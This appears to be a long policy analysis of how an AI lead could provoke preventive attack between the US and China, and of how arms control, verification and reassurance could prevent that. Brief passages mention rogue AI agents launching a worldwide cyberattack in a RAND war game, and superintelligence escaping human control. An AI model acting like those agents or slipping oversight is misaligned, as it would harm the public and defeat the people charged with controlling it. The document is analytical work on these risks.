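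The theoretical prediction is the same for all three versions, but players fought most when the pie was shrinking and least when it was growing. The established player challenged less often than predicted in every version, though the difference was clear only when the pie was growing. In a separate survey of 813 Americans, people thought conflict between the United States and China was more likely after reading about a slowing world economy than after reading about a growing one.

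AI might help keep the peace in this way if it made both countries richer. But the players in the experiment split the growing pie equally unless someone challenged, so their situation differed from that of a rival that expects the leader to keep nearly all the gains from AI. A challenge also could not stop the shift in power, because the players' strengths changed on schedule whatever they did. The game therefore tests whether people exploit an advantage while they have it, more than whether they fight to prevent a decline.

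A government would probably behave differently from the players in most of these experiments. Students lose a few dollars if they guess wrong, and nobody can destroy them for being weak. Real leaders might be more cautious because war kills people, or more aggressive because they fear for their country's survival. The games of Tingley, Abbink and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues also leave out a choice that matters for an unneeded lead. Power shifts automatically, so the rising player can't decide to stay as it is, and the declining player never learns that its opponent turned down a chance of mutual restraint.

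### War games about AI

War games put more experienced people in more realistic situations, but the organisers have much less control over what they are testing. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, describes them as a way to gain qualitative insight into strategy and decisions, and warns that they do not predict the outcomes of conflicts.

The best-known early game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. After 43 games over four years, the organisers thought that racing made the simulated world less stable. They also found that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

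TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all exports of chips to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players chose the ban, which suggests that informed people in a race may choose measures that corner their opponent. But the moderator decided how much the ban would raise the risk of invasion, so the game is better evidence of how the American side might behave than of how China would respond.

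RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, participants act as the American president's most senior security advisers. RAND gives them a crisis, staff present possible courses of action, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion towards a recommendation. This format strongly influences the results. Because the crisis has already begun, the games can't show whether the players would have caused it, and the prepared options may steer what they recommend.

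One of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, bears directly on the closing window. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Their advice also depended on how much time they believed was left. Decision-makers would reason this way if the theory is right. But the belief may not have caused the aggressiveness, since people who already favour tough policies may be more inclined to think that being first matters. RAND could test this by randomly choosing which groups are told that a lead would last six months and which are told ten years.

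A scenario called Robot Insurgency is more relevant to secret sabotage. In four runs, American players had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report found that they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A rival planning to sabotage the leader's project could not safely assume that hiding its role would keep the response mild.

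Even the larger exercises are small samples. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises about an accidentally released AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. If seven out of ten groups recommended the same thing, the share among similar groups could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The participants in the series also advise an American president, so the exercises offer little direct evidence of how leaders in Beijing would reason if they feared an American lead.

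Some exercises include the rival's side. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one that the Washington think tank held in July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the American government, and an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent may be good at imitating what China has done before, but its behaviour in a scenario where China expects to lose its ability to defend itself would be a guess, because none of those operations took place in that situation.

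*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries. The American team was trying to signal restraint, but the Chinese team thought it was preparing for combat. Although the exercise was not about AI, its result is the most worrying one for an AI leader that wants to reassure its rival. One simulation can't show how often this would happen, but it shows that people can make this mistake when they are trying to avoid a war. A leader that moved its AI project to protected sites and put its forces on alert might think it was only being careful, while its rival might conclude that there were only days left to act.

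Only the historical cases involve leaders who put their countries at risk. History can show that some states attack to stop a shift in power, but it includes too few nuclear-armed targets to give a useful estimate of how often an AI lead would provoke an attack. Experiments can show that the commitment problem causes fighting, at least among people who have little to lose. War games can reveal which arguments persuade officials and which signals they misread. None of this evidence tests whether a rival would be more likely to attack because the leader had refused mutual restraint. Experimenters could test this fairly cheaply by letting the declining player offer a binding limit before power shifts, then comparing how often that player fights after the other player refuses and after a shift that nobody chose.

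## Whether mutual restraint would have kept the window open

In the worked example, mutual restraint removed the reason to attack, but restraint works only while both states comply. A state that expects its rival to break out of the agreement has the same reason to strike first as one that expects a race. The agreement must therefore leave each side time to notice cheating and respond.

### How much warning an agreement needs

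In Fearon's model, the rival has a reason to attack if its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.50 to below about 0.42. An agreement therefore removes the reason for war if

(months to detect a breakout + months to answer it) × monthly shift in power < about 8 percentage points

Suppose a breakout shifts power by 2 points a month. If inspectors discover it after two months and the other side needs one month to restart its own programme, power shifts by 6 points and the peace should hold. If each step takes a month longer, power shifts by 10 points, which is above the 8-point limit. That limit assumes the cheating country hands over all of today's prize as compensation. If it offers only half, the limit falls to about 2 points.

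Suspicion can lead the rival to attack even if nobody cheats. Suppose the rival gets half the prize in every period of the agreement and would get nothing after a successful breakout. It would tolerate a 44 percent chance of a breakout if it faced the risk only once, but only about 7 percent per period if it faced the risk in every period. A long agreement therefore needs much better checks than a short one.

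Warning time may also shrink while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing stronger AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need less than six months, even though the visible gap in AI had not changed.

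In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, and 1 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. As the warning time shrinks, however, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the two countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Halving the cost would delay that point to almost 32 months.

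These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of the results is more informative. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so close rivals need better monitoring. Limiting chips as well as research would slow the loss of warning time.

A 32 percent chance of detection also gives the victim little protection, since about two thirds of attempted breakouts would still succeed. Detection deters cheating only if the victim would really restart the race, and the danger that makes restraint attractive can make that threat less believable. Gan considers a scenario in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A country that caught its rival cheating would then do better to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not be believable until about six months of safety research had made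 a race less deadly.

### Why arms control is rare

Countries could in principle avoid most of these problems by letting inspectors look at everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that this would work if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. Even a state that could arm very quickly could then make a deal, because its opponent would see a breakout at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. Until then, both would save the cost of an arms race. This may not fully hold for AI, because a growing stock of chips could make a later breakout faster than one at the start.

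Real inspectors can also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few shells an army has left. Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement's inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. Inspections meant to solve one commitment problem then create another, because nothing holds the inspecting state to a promise not to exploit what it learns.

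Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but proving this would have meant letting inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

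The agreements that succeeded mostly avoided inspections that would expose military secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers could count each other's battleships using spies and newspapers, so they limited battleships without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks were. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same access to American sites. They settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

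Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows that the arms races they studied were large, but not that secrecy explains 40 percent of all failures to agree. An article in War on the Rocks covers a broader range of cases and finds that arms control has been possible even in tense times.

An inspector who learned which AI data centres mattered most would have a list of targets, and an inspector with access to the models might steal them. Gan's calculation includes only the money spent on monitoring. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and pays about 0.86 for inspections, which leaves 0.64. If the inspections also exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to either country, that country would refuse to sign.

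### The "dead zone" and the proposed cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" where arms control is especially hard, because its military and civilian uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft, but AI inspectors might need to see the country's algorithms and training data, and how its armed forces use them.

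Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, use distinctive hardware or run on separate networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy its military AI. Companies might join to avoid losing business. The American chemical industry, for example, could have lost $600 million a year if it had stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.

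The cartel would do little to prevent a dangerous lead, because a member could label all its military systems correctly and still build superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if any secret lead would be short and reaching AGI first would not bring a massive advantage. Under those conditions, a rival would have little reason for a preventive attack anyway.

This objection to arms control is stronger against rules on military use than against a limit on development. If two countries agree not to train any AI above a certain size, inspectors need to find large collections of chips and check what the chips are doing, but they don't need to know whether a model is meant for hospitals or missiles. Inspections could still expose secrets, and that risk depends largely on whether inspectors can check the chips without seeing the models.

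### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the work into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips looks manageable because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Known data centres are harder to monitor, but if inspectors can't tell what one is doing, its operator can switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off.

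*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check for violations:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like electricity use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The hardware would ideally confirm what a developer had done without revealing the model, much as the missile sensor protected Soviet designs. But until engineers have done much more research, a determined state could probably get around the hardware checks. The three checks that rely on people could start sooner. If each had a 12 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 32 percent, just enough to deter cheating in Gan's example. Nobody knows whether 12 percent is realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International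 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the monitoring hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Testers could examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and a better than 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. Aarne and Petrie think reliable detection would make agreements more stable, because the other side could respond to cheating at once and limit the cheater to a small lead.

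Hidden data centres are the weakest point in verifying mutual restraint. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. With more work they could probably trace most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide it, but inspectors can't rule out sites equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is concealing them.

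How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit set for training runs. Four of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A site with 100,000 would pass the highest in less than ten months.

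As algorithms improve, a breakout needs less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the computing limit, and a cheater could make use of smaller hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Research is harder to police than computing power because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, it needs relatively few chips. That paper's suggestions for catching secret projects include search warrants and better lie detectors.

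*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Inspectors once used neutron readings to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. No comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system will do. But inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, so they could enforce a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on what AI can do.

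None of these methods prevents a country from leaving the agreement openly. The draft treaty calls for diplomacy and sanctions as the first response, and the threat of sabotage might add some pressure. The treaty's drafters also expect that leaders who fear a secret project elsewhere may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Restraint therefore seems most likely to have avoided the danger if the two countries had agreed early, while a breakout still needed a large site, to limit both large training runs and the growth of chip stocks. Even then, they would have had to check compliance mostly through people and spying until the verification hardware was ready. The draft treaty allows for this by starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter controls in stages. If those early checks would have been too weak to protect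 the leader, then it did need its lead.

### A lead as insurance

A government that doubts the checks might decide to race so that it will already be ahead if its rival cheats. This is probably the best argument for racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the worry behind it in a formula, in which a country's security is

its own AI capability − ψ × its opponent's AI capability

ψ measures how much an opponent's strength reduces the country's security. A country that pauses alone loses security each time its opponent advances. If ψ is 1, equal advances cancel out, so both countries can race without either becoming more secure. The formula leaves out the chance that racing provokes an attack, which is one drawback of seeking a lead as insurance.

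Suppose racing brings a 5 percent chance of an attack in which the leader would lose 10 units, and the leader would lose 8 if its rival cheated on an agreement. The expected loss is then 0.5 from racing and 8 times the chance of cheating from restraint. Racing is the better choice once the chance of cheating exceeds about 6 percent (0.5 divided by 8). If the chance of an attack is 20 percent, the expected loss from racing is 2, and racing is better only if the chance of cheating exceeds 25 percent.

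Few governments could be confident that a rival was less than 6 percent likely to cheat, so the argument for insurance is quite strong if the risk of an attack is low and nobody can check compliance. Verification weakens that argument by reducing the expected loss from cheating. The table assumes that the leader loses nothing if inspectors catch cheating in time.

| Share of cheating caught in time | Average loss from cheating | Racing pays above this chance of cheating (5% attack risk) | Racing pays above this chance of cheating (20% attack risk) |
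|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 6% | 25% |
| 32% | 5.4 | 9% | 37% |
| 50% | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 75% | 2 | 25% | never |
| 90% | 0.8 | 63% | never |

Verification should also make cheating less likely, which strengthens the case for restraint. But catching a cheat could restart the race, and if that race carried a 20 percent risk of attack, the 50 percent in the table would fall to 40 percent.

Restraint can also provoke an attack if one side suspects the other of a breakout. If the risk of attack is 2 percent under restraint and 5 percent in a race, racing adds only 3 percentage points. Without verification, racing is then the better choice once the chance of cheating exceeds about 4 percent.

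The lead might also fail to protect the leader, for example because the rival steals its models. If a lead prevents the loss only 80 percent of the time, the chance of cheating above which the leader should race rises from 6 percent to about 8. A leader that saw a 10 percent chance of cheating would still race, since its average loss would be 0.66 with racing and 0.8 with restraint.

That comparison assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the leader does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race, and that a country that holds back has other ways to stop its opponent from racing. If the rival would cheat 10 percent of the time under an agreement but would certainly race if the leader did, the leader's expected loss from racing would be 2.1 instead of 0.66, far more than its expected loss from the cheating that racing was meant to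 guard against.

### Loss of control and the cost of waiting

The comparison so far leaves out the danger that developers lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research and tempt developers to loosen restraints. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

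Even a small added risk of losing control changes the result. Suppose racing raises that risk by one percentage point, and the leader counts losing control as a loss of 100. This adds 1 to the expected loss from racing. Without verification, racing is then the better choice only if the chance of cheating exceeds about 19 percent when the attack risk is 5 percent, or about 38 percent when it is 20 percent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of losing control as high if the United States races to dominate AI and low under an internationally coordinated halt. The paper predicts that superintelligence built in the near future would escape control by default, so someone who thinks this less likely would add a smaller expected loss.

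A rival that cheats in secret could also lose control of its AI. If its hidden project had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the leader's loss from being cheated would rise from 8 to 13, and the 19 percent would fall to about 12 percent.

Holding back also delays new medicines and economic growth. If the leader counts that delay as a loss of 1, it cancels the extra harm from losing control in the example, and racing is again the better choice once the chance of cheating exceeds about 6 percent. A leader that counted the delay but saw no risk of losing control would race even if it were sure its rival would comply, unless it put the chance of provoking an attack above 10 percent.

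## How a leader can make its lead less threatening

A leader may not want to give up its lead, but it can try to weaken its rival's reason to attack. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never "trample" them by ending their independence. They call this policy "restraint." It is a form of unilateral assurance because, unlike mutual restraint, it lets the leader keep building AI and limits only how the leader uses it.

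Most of the proposals are for the US government, although companies build the AI. One reason is that the military already buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Another is that rivals may assume the companies and the government have closer ties than they do. When Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers saw it as an extension of American state power.

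### Why the rival would doubt a promise

A penalty that looks large today may look small to a leader with very powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the leader agrees to forfeit assets worth 5 percent of its yearly output if it tramples the rival's interests. If its economy then grows by 30 percent a year, those assets will be worth less than 0.4 percent of its output after ten years. The leader's past behaviour is also a poor guide to how it will act once it has such AI, because other countries could still constrain it in the past.

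The rival may also worry about a type shift, a change in the leader's aims before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest study both problems with a simple game. The leader is either security-seeking or expansionist, and only the leader knows which. It first sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m, either now or later. The rival then attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses c. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival. Trampling gives an expansionist leader G and a security-seeking leader nothing, and the rival loses L, which is more than c. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero.

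The model has four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader bears the burden and whether its later behaviour affects that burden. The examples below use c = 10, G = 40 and L = 30.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it stop an expansionist leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, only if it breaks its promise | a public pledge | yes, if m is at least 40 |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | money spent on a show of goodwill | no |
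| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | the upkeep of a joint research centre | no |
| Reducible cost | now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | a deposit held by a third country | yes, if m is at least 40 |

### Why sunk costs fail

A security-seeking leader would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid being attacked. An expansionist leader would sacrifice up to 50, because it would avoid the same attack and then gain 40 by trampling the rival. The expansionist leader would therefore copy any sacrifice that a security-seeking leader was willing to make. A sacrifice above 50 would deter the expansionist leader, but a security-seeking one would rather fight than make it. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason.

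Sunk costs can be more useful in an ordinary crisis than with an AI lead. A state that pays to mobilise its troops shows that it cares about the dispute, but the AI leader with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking harmless.

The result depends partly on assuming that both kinds of leader lose the same amount from war. If a security-seeking leader counted war as a loss of more than 50 and an expansionist one still counted it as 10, the security-seeking leader could make a payment that the other would refuse to make. A difference that large seems unlikely, particularly if the expansionist leader expected to gain far more than 40.

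### Penalties that could work

Tying hands works in the model if the leader would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. Both kinds of leader then make the promise, so the rival never learns which kind it faces. It doesn't need to know, because both kinds keep the promise.

Patell and Guest also show that the promise normally doesn't reveal which kind of leader is making it, because even an expansionist leader does better by promising than by being attacked. The exception is an expansionist leader that is very afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If it counts leaving the advantage unused as a loss of at least 10, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50, being attacked now is no worse for it than promising. It may then refuse to promise, which reveals its intentions but also starts the war.

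It is hard to see where a penalty of 40 would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A dominant leader might also no longer need other countries' cooperation. It would still lose by ruling as a hated tyrant instead of becoming rich and admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be large enough.

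For the type shift problem, write p for the chance that a security-seeking leader turns expansionist before it gains its advantage. Waiting then costs the rival pL on average, so it waits only if

p ≤ c / L

With the numbers above, the rival accepts a risk of up to one in three. It would accept much less risk if it could attack at a smaller loss to itself. If it would lose only 1 by using reliable sabotage, the limit would fall to about 3 percent. If that sabotage worked one time in five, the limit would be about 17 percent. A promise good enough to prevent open war might therefore not prevent sabotage.

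The formula assumes that a leader which became expansionist would break its promise. But a penalty large enough to deter a leader that is already expansionist would also deter a security-seeking leader that later became expansionist. The danger comes from a leader whose ambitions grow until the penalty no longer deters it. This is a reason to prefer penalties that bind later governments over evidence that the present one means well.

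### Deposits and weapons with locks

A leader could risk a larger penalty than lost reputation by placing assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the leader kept its promise. But if the assets were returned on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips permanently in a country the leader doesn't control. The leader could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise.

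The deposit would have to grow with the leader's computing power. If the chips abroad made up 20 percent of that power, and the total then doubled every year while the deposit stayed the same, their share would fall to 2.5 percent after three years. The leader might also try to take the chips back by force. It would have to do so at the same moment it attacked the rival, because the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed the attack.

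The leader could also make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version uses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The rival would need to know that the leader had not tampered with these weapons and that they made up most of the leader's arsenal. The leader would also have a reason to fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and the rival would have a reason to hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters certain airspace might be easier to agree on, because the missile only has to determine its own location.

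The leader could also arrange for some of its own AI systems or weapons to shut down automatically if it struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic shutdown would need some protection against false alarms, but a dominant leader might use any override to avoid the shutdown.

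### AI that refuses to help

Developers write model specifications to set out how they want their AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter. This would be a modest signal even if people could get around it, but developers and governments would have to solve several problems to make it a guarantee.

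Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. To rely on such refusals, the rival would have to test the original model, confirm that nobody had changed it and rule out secret systems that don't refuse. It would face many of the same difficulties as inspectors checking an agreement on mutual restraint.

Ordinary research could also lead to new weapons, so an AI that refused everything useful for conquest might have to refuse much valuable science. AI also increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so each system would have to pass the restriction on. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of doing so, the restriction would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. Patell and Guest add that a restriction nobody could remove might also stop developers from correcting dangerous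 mistakes.

### What a government could do sooner

Some measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could demand more information about covert operations and secret weapons programmes. The consultation requirement would need to be worded so that it covers very fast attacks by machines. One earlier bill might not have covered them, because it applied only to combat that was expected to last more than a week and involved members of the armed forces.

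The president could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Regular talks would give the rival fresh evidence about the leader's aims and help the leader learn whether the rival believed its assurances. Patell and Guest think each of these measures is too weak by itself, but that several together might be enough.

### When partial assurance is enough

Measures like these are more useful if the rival is unsure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a one in three chance of being trampled. Suppose it thinks a leader with a decisive advantage would trample it 80 percent of the time. If it is certain that the leader will gain one, the leader must lower that estimate from 80 percent to about 33 percent. This takes evidence that is eight times as likely to come from a leader that would spare the rival as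 from one that would trample it.

If the rival sees only a 60 percent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, bringing the 80 percent down to about 56 is enough, and the evidence needs to be only about three times as likely. If the rival sees a 40 percent chance, it wouldn't attack even without assurance, because the overall risk would be 32 percent.

The promise also needs to last only as long as the advantage. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the leader will turn against the rival, the total risk is about 27 percent over three years and 88 percent over twenty. A rival that expected to catch up within three years could accept the smaller risk and wait instead of attacking.

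But assurance can backfire by convincing the rival that the leader expects to become dominant. Suppose elaborate locks and deposits lower the chance that the leader would use an advantage from 80 to 50 percent, but raise the rival's estimate that the leader will gain one from 40 to 70 percent. The overall risk that the leader gains an advantage and uses it rises from 32 to 35 percent, and the rival now attacks. Patell and Guest recognise this danger in changing the rules for secret weapons, but think the benefit probably outweighs it because such changes are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming.

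A promise not to threaten the rival's survival also leaves out much of what the rival might fear. In the worked example, the rival needed about 22 percent of the later prizes to stay at peace, and a leader could respect its sovereignty while leaving it with none of them. Fearon's declining states feared this kind of peace. But for a nuclear-armed rival, survival is probably the only stake that could justify a major war, so a promise limited to survival might still prevent the worst outcome.

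### Denial, punishment and reward

The leader can also change what the rival expects from an attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three approaches:

- Protect and preempt, which makes an attack less likely to succeed.
- Threaten and respond, which makes an attack more costly.
- Reassure and reward, which makes peace more attractive.

Protection includes hiding data centres, defending them and keeping spare capacity. The leader pays for most of it in advance, and the attacker can still choose whichever weak point remains. Protection also works badly against attacks that would lose the rival very little. If the rival lost only 0.01 in total by attacking and could recover 2, an attack would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.5 percent. Mueller notes that protection could extend to attacking the rival's weapons first, which would risk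 starting the war the leader wanted to avoid.

Threats of retaliation may cost less, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But Washington would probably not use nuclear weapons over minor sabotage, and Beijing knows this. Milder threats are easier to believe but depend on the leader knowing who attacked. The sabotage operation in the earlier example was worth 0.1 to the rival. If the leader could identify the saboteur half the time, threatening a loss of more than 0.2 would deter the operation. If it could do so only a tenth of the time, the threatened loss would have to exceed 1.

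A leader could reassure and reward its rival with, for example, joint AI development, trade in technology or more openness about its plans. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. An international AI project that left China out might still reassure Beijing a little if America's allies had a moderating influence. But reputations change slowly, and a rival that already distrusts the leader will tend to notice whatever confirms its suspicions.

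These approaches can conflict. Sharing technology may calm the rival but also give it better tools for an attack. Forces that can retaliate can usually also attack first. And if the leader leaves its data centres exposed to show that it accepts being vulnerable, it can't also protect them as fully as possible.

Hardening data centres can provoke an attack. If a leader begins work that will make sabotage useless within a year, its rival is about to lose its chance to act. In the earlier sabotage example, a rival in that position should sabotage at once if it is more than about 83 percent sure that the lead is dangerous.

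Suppose the rival is initially 75 percent sure that the leader is dangerous. If dangerous leaders would harden their data centres 90 percent of the time and harmless ones 50 percent, seeing the work begin raises the rival's estimate to 84 percent, and it attacks before the work is finished. If harmless leaders would harden just as often as dangerous ones, the rival's estimate would stay at 75 percent and it would wait. The attacks on data centres in 2026 may have made hardening less alarming, because every country now has an ordinary reason to do it.

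Mueller thinks several measures avoid these conflicts. Spare computing capacity costs money but poses little threat to anyone, and better ways to identify attackers seem useful under any strategy. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The government would give up almost nothing by following this advice, but companies looking for investment have good reason to keep making exaggerated claims.

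### Mazarr's proposal and the Rideout strategy

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The strategy combines reassurance with protection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare its whole society for AI-related attacks and accidents.

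If both sides promise not to attack, the rival gives up more than the leader, because the rival is running out of time to attack. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. Mazarr's proposal relies more on the idea that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, there would be no single moment when an attack was needed. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts also expect a gradual competition.

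The proposal's riskiest assumption is probably that the transition will be gradual, because AI has improved so quickly in 2026. The assumption that progress will be uneven looks safer, since new weapons will still need factories and tests.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely less on promises. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

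Rideout mainly makes an attack less likely to succeed when the leader uses it. It might do more for peace if the rival used it. If China could counter new American weapons, it would lose less by being behind and so have less reason to attack. A leader that wanted to avoid war might therefore welcome China taking purely defensive measures of this kind, although they would also reduce the military value of the leader's own lead.

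An unsigned critique of the strategy, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), argues that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. It also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but want a new intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of AI early. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a new weapon usually leaves more visible traces than a new model does. The critique's other main objection, that defenders might have no time to develop countermeasures if AI began improving itself very quickly, is harder to answer.

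The scenario in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) goes much further towards reassurance. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country also deliberately leaves its computing power vulnerable to destruction by the others. These measures would shrink the power shift directly, but the leader would have to give up most of its lead.

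The table shows what each measure could do if it worked as intended.

| Measure | Does it shrink the power shift? | Does it make the promise more believable? | Does it make attack less attractive by cost or chance of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges and new laws | no | slightly | no |
| Chips held abroad | slightly | yes, if the deposit is large enough | no |
| AI that refuses to help with conquest | yes, if the rival can check it | yes, if the rival can check it | no |
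| Weapons that work only in defence | yes, if they make up most of the arsenal | yes, if the rival can check them | slightly |
| Hardened data centres | no | no | yes, once finished |
| Threats of retaliation | no | no | yes, if the leader can identify the attacker |
| Countermeasures built by the rival | yes | no | no |
| Letting others catch up | yes | less need for a promise | no |

The measures a government could adopt soonest mostly affect the last column. They can delay an attack, but a rival that fears for its survival might still look for another way to carry one out. The measures that address the cause of its fear mostly need better technology or a leader willing to give up part of its advantage. RAND's later "Freedom of Action" strategy would fund some of that technology, including tools to verify possible agreements (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

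### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that the point of restraint is to benefit the United States, though some people will object that a country shouldn't make concessions to an adversary simply because the adversary might attack. War with a country as powerful as China would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

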